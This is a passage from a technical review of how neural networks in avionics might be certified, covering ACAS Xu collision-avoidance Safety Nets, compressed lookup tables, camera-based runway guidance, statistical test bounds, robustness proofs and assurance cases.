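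Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, applied this reasoning to the draft of ED-324/ARP6983. They presented it as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Several of them belonged to the committee writing the standard, but they describe the paper as their own reading of unfinished work. The standard is still unpublished, so nobody can yet say whether the argument meets it.

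In the 2021 version of the argument, the researchers already recognised that conforming to standardised data, on which the argument rests, might not be enough. They therefore added simulated encounters to compare how the table and the network-based system behave in operation. The simulations can reveal a difference that builds up over an encounter, which a comparison of single advisories would miss.

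### Checking every grid point

In June 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center released the first Safety Nets that others can download and reproduce. They used the open-source systems HorizontalCAS (40 networks) and VerticalCAS (nine networks). They ran each network on every grid point of its table, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

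They also trained and tested the networks on the same data, the complete table. This would normally be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones, which is why EASA wants separate test data. Here the aircraft rounds every input to a grid point, so the network never receives an input it wasn't trained on, and the designers want it to memorise the table. The test therefore counts all the errors instead of estimating them from a sample.

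The researchers varied the number of layers, their width, the activation function and the output format, and trained each combination five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training the networks to output only the best advisory, instead of every advisory's score, made the store at least ten times smaller in the median case. The researchers suspect that HorizontalCAS networks make extra errors where an angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, the same jump that preceded one of Bak and Tran's collisions. Giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle would remove the jump, but they left this for later work.

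The table below uses mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5 per cent larger than megabytes. The last row is calculated from the number of grid points.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Networks and store | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
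| No network, one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4,096 MiB needed for the ACAS Xu table, which makes HorizontalCAS about 860 times smaller and VerticalCAS about 18 times smaller. But these networks replace much simpler tables than the ACAS Xu one. HorizontalCAS, for instance, has only one speed for each aircraft.

The last row is a fairer comparison. The networks output only the best advisory, so a list of the best advisory at each grid point provides the same information, and one byte per point is more than enough. For HorizontalCAS this list is less than half the size of the Safety Net, and for VerticalCAS less than a sixth. The VerticalCAS store is large because its format uses about 280 bytes per entry. The researchers estimate that a compact format would cut the total to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the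 one-byte list, but half a byte is enough to encode any of the nine advisories, which would reduce the list to about 17 MiB. The study shows that Safety Nets can be built and checked completely, but it does not show that they save memory.

### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) present a stronger competitor in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compress the full ACAS Xu tables for turns, which have about 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories. They write each state as 30 bits and build a binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on the value of one bit at a time. If every situation beyond a certain distance has the same advisory, a few branches cover millions of states. The diagram also stores identical branches only once.

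Boniol and colleagues' diagram shrinks each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory. For a network with a Safety Net, they cite at least 65 MB per table, even with one input fixed. On an ordinary desktop computer, the diagram also ran about three times as fast as the networks on average. The program has about 1.5 million lines of generated code, which is unusual for certification, but they checked it against every entry in the tables.

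They also compared five of the original ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched between 92 and 99 per cent of the entries that advise no turn, but only 57 to 70 per cent of those that advise a turn. The gap may be partly due to a change in the tables, because the networks imitate an early version. Even so, it shows that a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent errors in the situations that matter most. A Safety Net corrects such errors, but each error it corrects adds to the stored table.

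### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues state that their Safety Nets guarantee "100% correct" outputs across the discretised input space, meaning at the grid points. Between grid points, the system gives the advisory for the nearest one. In HorizontalCAS, the grid directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, a 4.5-degree shift moves the intruder's apparent position about 1,600 feet sideways, more than three times the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision.

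Accounts differ on whether the original table also uses the nearest point. Boniol and colleagues say it does, while Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring points. If the table interpolates, a Safety Net can disagree with it between stored points even though both give the same answer at every stored point. Suppose a turn scores 1 and flying straight scores 0 at one point, while at the next point a turn scores 0 and flying straight scores 9. Four tenths of the way from the first point to the second, the blended scores are 0.6 for turning and 3.6 for flying straight, so the table advises flying straight, but the Safety Net uses the scores at the first point and advises a turn.

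A brief error at long range may do no harm, because the system gets new measurements a second later. Showing this requires analyzing whole encounters. Bak and Tran's backward search would suit the rounded system well, because the system's advice is the same throughout each grid cell. The box proofs avoid rounding the network's inputs, but they accept more than one advisory from the network in boxes where the table's advice changes.

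"Correct" also refers only to the best advisory, whereas ACAS Xu uses the scores of all five to allow for sensor error and to deal with more than one intruder. Boniol and colleagues discard the scores and acknowledge that their diagrams therefore handle only one intruder. Christensen and colleagues discard them too, so their Safety Nets have the same limit. Damour and colleagues' networks do output scores, but their proofs cover only which advisory is best.

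A system that agrees with the table is only as safe as the table. Boniol and colleagues found that in some situations the ACAS Xu table contains a strong turn command even though the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds, and a perfect Safety Net would issue the same command.

### When a complete check is a test and when it is a proof

Running a program on its inputs is testing, however many inputs engineers try. But if the number of inputs is finite and engineers try them all, the results show whether the program behaves correctly on every input, just as a proof would. The FAA has this case in mind when it accepts that exhaustive tests can fully characterise a simple system.

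When the aircraft rounds the inputs, the network can receive only a finite set of grid points, and engineers can check them all. Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex study that 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faults in a network because its inputs are continuous. Rounding removes that objection for single inputs, but the objection still applies to whole encounters because the aircraft move continuously.

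The evidence is strongest if engineers run the check on the flight computer with the final program, because they then need not show separately that compiling the program or moving it to another processor left its answers unchanged. Christensen and colleagues used a workstation, where each answer took about 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS. At that speed, a full check takes under a minute for the first system and about half an hour for the second, so an applicant could easily repeat it on a much slower flight computer. The code that rounds the inputs and searches the store also needs verification, but it is ordinary software, which DO-178C covers.

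A box contains infinitely many inputs, so tests cannot cover them all. Damour and colleagues' comparison therefore has to be a proof, and an applicant would have to show that the solvers are sound. Reluplex, one of the three solvers they used, does not guarantee soundness because of its rounding errors.

Christensen and colleagues match the grid check to 11 of the objectives in EASA's Issue 02. The check fits LM-10 best, because it compares the trained model with its specification at every grid point. It also addresses the generalisation objectives, LM-04 and LM-14, because the network never receives new inputs on which it could perform worse.

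The case for LM-12, on stability, is weaker. The researchers treat stability as a by-product of checking every grid point. But halfway between two points with different advisories, an error of one foot can change which point the program uses, and therefore the advisory. The original table has similar jumps, and an applicant could argue that they are acceptable, but the grid check does not show that they are. The check also does not replace the tests on the aircraft's own equipment that IMP-11 requires.

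EASA's limit of DAL C is a further obstacle. A network that chooses ACAS Xu's advisories would probably need a higher level, and on a strict reading the stored table would not count as a backup that lowers the required level. An applicant would have to persuade EASA that a complete check removes the reason for the limit. The applicant would have a good case, since EASA set the limit partly because it lacked methods that could meet its hardest objectives at higher levels.

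### Few inputs and a complete answer

Each added input multiplies the number of grid points. Each HorizontalCAS network has 53,792 points for its three inputs, and adding the two speeds as inputs, with 12 values each, would raise that to 7.7 million. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid with similar spacing over the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network. At the present error rate of 0.35 per cent, each network would need about 4.2 million stored corrections instead of about 190. They warn that the sizes they report do not predict those of a production system.

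The method also needs the right answer for every grid point. Dynamic programming supplies these answers for collision avoidance. An existing program, which is accurate but slow, could supply them for the network that suggests cruise altitudes. Developers who have only labelled examples can store corrections for those examples, but the corrections will not help with any other input.

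## Reading runways from camera images, where no full specification exists

A Safety Net needs the right answer for every input the network can receive, and nobody has those answers for a camera. Engineers also cannot use a solver to check that the network finds every runway, because that would require a mathematical definition of a runway image. They have images that people have labelled, so most of their evidence has to come from tests.

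The main example is a landing system from Daedalean, a company in Zurich. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean published a joint study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, which introduced the W-shaped process. A second study followed in 2021. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, current version 2024), examines how to move a trained network to the aircraft's computer without losing its performance guarantees, using a system that detects other aircraft as the example. Daedalean also worked with the FAA, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the landing system and its flight tests in detail.

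### From pixels to a position

The system guides small aircraft towards paved runways in daylight, from 2 nautical miles out to 0.3. A camera takes six images per second, and each passes through four stages:

1. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and a conventional program tracks it from frame to frame.
2. A second network receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the runway and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline.
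3. A formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway.
4. A filter smooths the positions over time.

Only the first two stages lack a full specification. The third is ordinary geometry, which engineers can verify like any other code. A pilot can also check the networks' output, because the display shows the outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the database has the correct runway width, the position is right.

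The formula needs the width because a 20-metre runway seen from one kilometre looks like a 40-metre runway seen from two. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, the calculated distance and height are both 6 per cent too small, while the descent angle stays correct. In a test flight, a slightly wrong width made the system underestimate its distance and height.

The required rigour depends on what the output is used for. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function DAL C if it only advises a pilot. If it steers the aircraft, undetected errors could cause a crash into the ground, so the function needs DAL A. EASA uses the advisory version as a worked example in Issue 02, but assumes that it can contribute to hazardous failures. A function with that effect would normally require DAL B, which is above EASA's limit for learned components.

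### Measuring errors and choosing images

EASA suggests measuring the runway-detection network by its recall, the share of real runways that it finds, and its precision, the share of its detections that are real runways. If 1,000 images each show one runway and the network finds 900 of them but also reports 20 that do not exist, its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 98 per cent. Engineers can raise one and lower the other by changing the minimum confidence score at which the network reports a runway.

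Engineers score the rectangle that the network draws around a runway by dividing the area it shares with the correct rectangle by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union (IoU). EASA uses the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the IoU. If both rectangles are 100 pixels wide and 20 high, a sideways error of 10 pixels leaves 1,800 shared pixels out of 2,200, an IoU of 0.82. A vertical error of 2 pixels gives the same score, although the two errors could affect the guidance very differently.

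EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) raises this problem in general terms. It is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project carried out for the agency by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The three partners tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, the inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu. They found that the usual measures capture only a network's technical performance, so engineers still have to work out how its errors affect the whole system. An accuracy of 95 per cent, for instance, does not show how the errors in the other 5 per cent are distributed.

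Engineers also have to decide which images to collect. Balduzzi and colleagues divided three parameters of the aircraft's position into ten bands each, forming 1,000 boxes, and found at least one image in about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes were dangerous situations to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The collection also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and had too few images in bad weather. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that their data were not complete enough. EASA is more optimistic in its worked example and considers that all the objectives for learning assurance can be fully covered.

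A dataset can fill every box in a coverage table and still have gaps that no listed parameter describes. While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends. A table of distance, weather and time of day would not have shown that such images were missing, because none of those parameters describes a river with two bridges. The MLEAP team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tried could isolate even some of these factors, and all of the methods needed careful interpretation by experts.

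The test images must also be independent of the training images. Frames taken a sixth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an engineer who split them at random would test the network on images almost the same as those used in training. In EASA's example, the developers divide the data by runway and by landing, so that the test set includes runways absent from the training data. A separate group creates the test set, the developers have no access to it, and nobody labels it until the test phase.

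The flight tests in Florida in March 2021 included two runways at Vero Beach that were not in the networks' training data. On one of them, the system performed well in two of four approaches. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. It performed well on the second runway, even with the sun in the camera's view. The tests included eighteen approaches in total, which was enough to reveal faults but far too few to measure how often they occur.

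### How far a test result carries over to new images

The simplest generalisation bound, the statistical limit that applicants check under EASA's LM-14, concerns errors that either happen or do not, such as missing a runway. Suppose a network makes this error on a share *q* of *n* independent test images. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its true error rate *p* on images of the same kind satisfies

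*p* ≤ *q* + √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* ).

With 10,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, the second term is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 0.012. A network that misses 2 per cent of the test runways therefore misses at most 3.2 per cent of all such runways, with 95 per cent confidence, whatever its size or design.

Engineers could avoid the need for a separate test set if they could apply such a bound to the training images. But training chooses the weights to fit those images, so the bound has to allow for every network that training could have chosen. If there are *M* of them, it becomes

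*p* ≤ *q* + √( (ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n* ),

where *q* is now the error rate on the training images. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the second term is √(22,000,000 / 200,000), or about 10.5. The bound is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 110 billion images, which a camera taking six per second would need almost 600 years to collect.

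Researchers have found tighter bounds by showing that a trained network is simpler than its number of weights suggests. If engineers can compress the million weights into 32,000 bits without changing the network's answers, the second term falls to 0.33, which makes the bound meaningful but still loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound of this type for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It guarantees an accuracy of just over 5 per cent for a network that achieves 65 per cent on validation images. The MLEAP team similarly found that the bounds they tried were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They warn that some measures of complexity even indicate the opposite of what is true.

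The test-set bound is tighter because engineers fix the network before they see the results, so *M* is 1. If they try 100 networks on the same 10,000 test images and keep the best, *M* is 100 and the margin grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. That is tolerable only if they count every network they tried. Cima and colleagues accept that developers may evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that the guarantee no longer holds unless developers control this carefully.

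Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a test-set bound for the average error in each of the six numbers that describe the runway. They measure each error in units of the uncertainty that the network itself reports, and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of at most 5. The margin is then

*z* × *σ* / √*n*,

where *z* depends on the required confidence. They choose a very strict level, with less than a one-in-ten-million chance that any of the limits is wrong, which makes *z* about 5.7. For a million images, the margin is 5.7 × 5 / 1,000, or about 0.029. The average error in one of the six numbers was 0.284, so the true average lies between 0.255 and 0.313.

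The million images are hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that a test set of that size would give the same errors as their validation set. They estimate that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need six weeks to label them.

Even that many images would give a weaker guarantee than the formula suggests, because the images are not independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors remain correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. A million frames therefore provide about as much information as 56,000 independent ones, which widens the margin from 0.029 to about 0.12.

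Differences between runways are a more serious problem. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. The bound therefore does not measure how often a pilot will meet another runway like it. To estimate that, engineers would have to count runways instead of images. By the rule of three, if the network showed no such bias on 30 randomly chosen runways, it could still be biased on up to 10 per cent of all runways. Lowering this limit to 1 per cent would take 300 runways, however many images each one provided.

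A bound on the average error also does not limit the largest error. The average can be 0.3 even if the network is badly wrong on an occasional image. Such errors would be extremely rare under the assumed normal distribution, but Balduzzi and colleagues' own plots deviate from it mostly at the extremes, which are what matter for a landing.

### Filtering across frames

An error in a single frame need not affect the guidance, because the system combines many frames. The tracker drops a runway only after the network has missed it in several consecutive frames. Suppose the network misses the runway in 10 per cent of frames, independently. If the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, the chance of losing it during a five-minute track of 1,800 frames is 1.6 per cent. If the limit is ten misses, the chance falls to 1.6 in ten million.

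The second figure depends almost entirely on assuming that misses are independent. Glare that hides the runway in one frame will probably hide it in the next ten, which take less than two seconds. In an extreme case, where misses last for whole three-second blocks and each block has a 10 per cent chance of being missed, the tracker would almost certainly lose the runway at least once in the 100 blocks that make up five minutes. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the three-second correlation in the other network, not in the tracker, so the tracker's real figure could lie anywhere between these extremes. They acknowledge that a complete assessment would have to account for correlations.

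The final stage of the system is a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position from its recent movement and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The more uncertain the measurement, the smaller the correction. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated 20 runs each of a straight and a curved approach. The calculated positions were very noisy without a filter, especially on the curved approach. The Kalman filter removed the large outliers.

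These simulations again drew the error in each frame independently. Averaging 18 independent errors reduces them by a factor of about four, but it does not reduce an error that is the same in every frame. Issue 02 relies on the filter to control how errors depend on one another over time, but the filter is designed on the assumption that they are independent. The filter also cannot remove a constant error, such as the one from a wrong runway width.

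### Two networks that must agree

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to meet the existing software standard instead of waiting for a new one. Their system reads the signs beside taxiways and runways. An earlier version only informed the pilot and needed DAL D. The new version can warn the crew or brake automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, so it needs DAL C.

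To reach that level, the researchers ran two different networks in parallel:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, proposes locations and then classifies |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their outputs. If the sign types match and the rectangles have an IoU of at least 0.32, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

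The researchers chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not because a larger disagreement would be dangerous. Two equal-sized rectangles reach that value when slightly less than half of each overlaps the other. This may be adequate for reading a sign, but it is a loose check on the sign's position. Marking an output as invalid prevents a false warning but can suppress a true one, so the crew must know when the system is not working.

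Most of the DO-178C evidence still applies. Planning, configuration management, quality assurance and source code checks hardly change, so Dmitriev and colleagues focused on 23 other objectives, a few of them from a related standard. They treated the datasets as the high-level requirements and the trained networks as the low-level requirements. Testing a network on its test set then shows that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones.

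| How the study dealt with the objective | Number |
|---|---|
| Met directly, mostly by peer review and by testing the networks | 14 |
| Covered by tests of the networks instead of the final executable program | 4 |
| Justified by having two networks and a monitor | 5 |

The new evidence mainly concerned data. The researchers wrote requirements specifying which airports, weather, times of day and camera positions the images had to cover, and tagged each image with the requirements it helped meet. A tool then produced tables linking each requirement to its images and each image to its requirements, much as engineers trace code to requirements.

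Tracing shows which conditions appear in the data, but not which combinations of them do. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three bands for each of three camera measurements, which makes 1,296 combinations. The published table covers 552 images, so more than half of the combinations must be missing. All the images also come from simulators. The second network's average precision of 100 per cent on its test set is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect real signs, which may be dirty, faded or partly hidden.

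The five objectives in the last row of the table include traceability from the network to its requirements and structural coverage. The researchers could not meet these in the usual way, and argue instead that the second network would expose an error in the first. This argument holds only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake. If each independently misreads one sign in 100, both will misread the same sign about once in every 10,000. If they share a tenth of their mistakes, that rate rises to at least one in 1,000.

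Different software and different simulators make shared mistakes less likely, but both networks learned from images of the same three airports. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the two rectangles agree, but not how often both networks are wrong at the same time. The experiment with 27 program versions that Butler and Finelli discussed is a reason to measure how often this happens instead of assuming it is rare.

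The argument assigns each network development assurance level (DAL) D and relies on the pair to reach DAL C. It might also fail under EASA's current guidance, Issue 02, which does not allow engineers to lower the level of items inside the AI part of a system in this way. The study is a research demonstration, and no authority has approved the system.

### What a proof about one image can guarantee

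Although engineers cannot define "runway" mathematically, they can define a change to an image, so local robustness proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks are still possible.

For example, suppose a network takes only two pixels as input. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the runway pixel is 200 and the grass pixel is 120. The network calculates ReLU(runway − grass − 30) and reports a runway if the result is above zero. Here the result is 50, so it reports a runway.

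Suppose the light changes and adds the same amount *b* to both pixels:

- From *b* = −120 to *b* = 55, the difference between the pixels remains 80, so the answer does not change.
- Above 55, the runway pixel is stuck at 255 while the grass keeps getting brighter. The difference is 135 − *b*, which stays above 30 as long as *b* is below 105.
- Below −120, the grass pixel is stuck at 0 while the runway keeps getting darker. The difference is 200 + *b*, which stays above 30 as long as *b* is above −170.

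The network therefore reports a runway for every brightness change between −170 and 105. A solver can also handle the limits of the brightness scale, because the smaller of *v* and 255 equals 255 − ReLU(255 − *v*), which can be added to the network as another ReLU unit.

Suppose that each pixel can change independently by up to *e*, as with sensor noise. In the worst case, the runway gets darker by *e* and the grass gets brighter by *e*, so the difference is 80 − 2*e*. The proof succeeds only if *e* is below 25. A claim that a network is "robust" therefore means little unless the applicant states the kind and size of the disturbance.

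The kind of disturbance also determines how hard the proof is. A single number describes a brightness change, however many pixels the image has. As that number varies, the network's output changes in a straight line between the points where units switch on or off, so a solver can follow it from one end of the range to the other. Separate changes to each pixel of a 128 by 128 crop involve more than 16,000 numbers, compared with five inputs for an ACAS Xu network.

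Like Issue 02, EASA's MLEAP project found that tools can mostly verify only local robustness, except for networks with few inputs. It rated formal methods as suitable for showing that a trained network is stable, and statistical methods for estimating its bias and variance. It recommended combining the two, and noted that most formal tools were still academic, with a few industrial ones beginning to appear.

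A robustness proof shows that the network's answer stays the same, but it does not show that the answer is correct. If the landing system mistakes the river with two bridges for a runway, a proof might show that it makes the same mistake in any light. A person still has to label the original image correctly. For stability and for robustness in adverse conditions, Issue 02's example cites maps of which parts of the image influence the network most, and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the calculated position. It does not use robustness proofs for the landing system. The maps can reveal a network that relies on a nearby building instead of the runway, but they do not limit how far its output can change.

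Changes in the camera's position need a different property. The landing system reports where the aircraft is, so its answer should change when the camera moves, whereas a sign classifier should keep its answer because a sign means the same thing from any angle. Suppose the image shifts sideways by a fraction *t* of a pixel. Each new pixel is then (1 − *t*) times one old pixel plus *t* times its neighbour, so a single number, *t*, again describes the disturbance. Engineers could try to prove that, for every *t* from 0 to 1, the runway edge reported by the network also moves by *t* of a pixel, to within 0.2 of a pixel.

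Larger camera movements are harder to describe. Geometry is enough to predict how a flat runway looks from a new position, but trees and buildings shift against the background and reveal things that the original image does not show. An exact description would need a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, and a proof based on that model would apply only to places that match it.

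## Combining proofs and test records in one safety argument

An applicant usually has more than one kind of evidence about a learned component. Engineers can use tests to estimate how often a landing system's network fails to detect a runway, and a proof to show that no change in brightness alters its answer for one image. For a collision-avoidance network, they might have a proof for encounters with an intruder that flies steadily and simulations for all other encounters. They can combine such evidence by completing a list of objectives, writing a structured argument, or calculating a probability.

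### One objective at a time

DO-333 uses the first method, substitution. The applicant meets each objective by test or by proof, subject to the conditions for credit described earlier. EASA's Issue 02 works in much the same way, so an applicant could submit test results for LM-09, on performance, and a proof for IMP-06, on conversion for the aircraft. Nobody calculates an overall failure rate from the completed list of objectives.

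Substitution is easy to administer, and the safety record of airliners supports it. But Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) object in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that engineers have no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions keeps the failure rate below a given limit.

A list can also hide an assumption that several items share. Suppose a proof and a set of simulations both assume that intruders never turn faster than 1 degree per second. The applicant marks two objectives as met, but if real intruders turn faster, both pieces of evidence lose their value.

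### An assurance case for a collision-avoidance network

An assurance case makes such dependencies visible. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. At every step, the writer states the context, the assumptions, and the reason the lower claims justify the higher one, which Holloway and Graydon call a warrant. When they reconstructed the case behind DO-178C, they found the warrants hard to discern.

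Here is a small safety case for an imaginary network. Like the retrained HorizontalCAS, the network has a proof that covers intruders turning at up to 0.2 degrees per second.

| | Claim | Support | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 5 in 100,000 encounters end in an NMAC | Claims 2 to 6 | Argument |
| 2 | None do if the intruder turns at 0.2 degrees per second or less | Closed-loop analysis | Proof |
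| 3 | At most 5 per cent of intruders turn faster | Radar records of past traffic | Assumption, backed by data |
| 4 | At most 1 in 1,000 encounters with those intruders end in an NMAC | 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure | Test |
| 5 | The program on the aircraft gives the same advice as the analysed network | Limit on the difference; runs on the flight computer | Proof and test |
| 6 | Sensors and aircraft behave as the analysis and simulations assume | Flight tests | Assumption, backed by tests |

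Claim 1 follows from the proof and the simulations together. The proof rules out failures in 95 per cent of encounters, and the simulations limit the failure rate in the other 5 per cent to 1 in 1,000, which gives an overall limit of 5 in 100,000. By the rule of three, an applicant without the proof would need 60,000 failure-free simulations across all kinds of encounter to support the same limit, 57,000 more than with the proof. Claim 3 is the weakest part of the argument. If 20 per cent of intruders turn faster than the proof allows for, the limit in claim 1 rises to 20 in 100,000, even though the proof and the simulation results still hold.

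Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a safety case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Reviewers should therefore look for "defeaters", such as finding that the radar records contain hardly any small drones, which can turn sharply. Evidence must support a useful claim as well as a measured one. For example, an applicant who reports that the solver answered all 186 questions still has to explain which dangerous advice those answers exclude.

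Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument to be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if all the lower ones are. Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, considers this impossible for a system in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the case can still be deductive if its writers list what they do not know and either monitor it in operation or accept it as a residual risk. In the example, the writers could count how often intruders turn faster than 0.2 degrees per second once the system is in service, and revise claim 3 if the share exceeds 5 per cent.

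### Guarding the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) doubt that such a safety argument can rely much on a learned component. They start from the familiar point that tests alone cannot support a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. For conventional software, the missing confidence comes from a thorough understanding of how the program works. But developers arrive at a network's weights by experiment, and nobody understands them in enough detail. They conclude that safety should depend on the network as little as possible, and that simpler, conventional parts should check it while it runs.

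How well a guard works depends on what it can detect. For example, suppose an uncrewed aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can detect that it is leaving, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back, whatever the network does. A guard on a self-driving car is much weaker if it relies on the same learned vision system as the car, because it will miss any pedestrian that system misses.

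One remedy is to add a second learned system with its own sensors or training data. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two systems' failure rates, since both may make the same mistakes, like the networks in the runway sign classifier. They would instead use the second system to reduce how often a crude but trustworthy backup has to act. Nuclear plants use a similar series of systems. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system needs the highest assurance.

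This approach suits collision avoidance better than camera-based landing, because a conventional guard could use the same measured distances and directions as the ACAS Xu networks. A guard for the landing system would need another way to locate the runway, such as satellite navigation, and could protect the aircraft only where that was available.

Other researchers expect learned components to earn credit directly, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness" perspective. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong and colleagues break a safety target for the whole system down into reliability requirements for the network. They then assess the network by combining robustness verification with the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose 90 per cent of a landing system's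 images are clear and 10 per cent are hazy, and the network errs on one in 10,000 clear images and one in 100 hazy ones. The weighted error rate is about 1 in 900, and hazy images account for more than nine-tenths of the errors, so the developers should improve the network's performance on those images.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this work meets many of their conditions, but much of its evidence comes from statistical models of the network's reliability, and they would still want checks during operation. They also suggest that proving properties of a network is often closer to static analysis, which rules out certain kinds of fault, than to a full proof of correctness, and this is a fair description of the ten ACAS Xu properties.

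Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is less convincing for very small networks. Nobody can explain how the weights of a HorizontalCAS network produce its advice, but engineers have checked that advice at every grid point and stored a correction wherever it was wrong. Complete knowledge of a component's behavior can replace an understanding of how it works. This is possible only when the component has few inputs and there is a table of right answers. Bloomfield and Rushby limit their conclusion to "most current applications".

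### What clean tests add to a prior belief

Neither a list of objectives nor an assurance case has to produce a number. Bayesian reasoning can, if someone is willing to state how likely the component was to be free of a fault before testing began. Call this prior chance *t*, and suppose the fault, if present, makes a fraction *q* of runs fail. A fault-free component passes *n* independent tests for certain, while a faulty one passes them all with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the component is free of the fault is therefore

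*t* / ( *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ ).

*Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) gives a more general version that allows for many possible failure rates. Both versions assume that the test oracle detects every failure, and predicting performance in service again requires tests that represent real use.

Realistic values of *q*, taken from Bak and Tran's random simulations of the ACAS Xu networks, are about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ with changing altitude and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in level flight. The table shows what an assessor should believe about a network that might have a fault of either kind.

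| Prior chance of no fault | Failure rate of the fault | Clean runs | Chance of no fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 million | 52% |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 63 million | 95% |
| 90% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 million | 90.6% |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 million | practically 100% |

If 1.5 million simulations ran without a failure, the assessor could rule out the more frequent fault but would learn almost nothing about the rare one. A proof that raises the prior chance from 50 to 90 per cent is much stronger evidence about the rare fault.

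The calculation makes sense only for a property that the component could satisfy without exception. A network that finds runways will always miss some, so its chance of being fault-free is zero however many tests it passes, and its developers can estimate only an error rate.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In practice the assessor does not know *q*. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that engineers usually cannot show that a fault, if present, would cause failures at some minimum rate. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, here the value of *t*. The method then finds the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

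Suppose a network has a prior chance of 50 per cent of being fault-free and passes 1.5 million simulated encounters. The chance that it will also pass the next *m* is

( *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ ) / ( *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ ).

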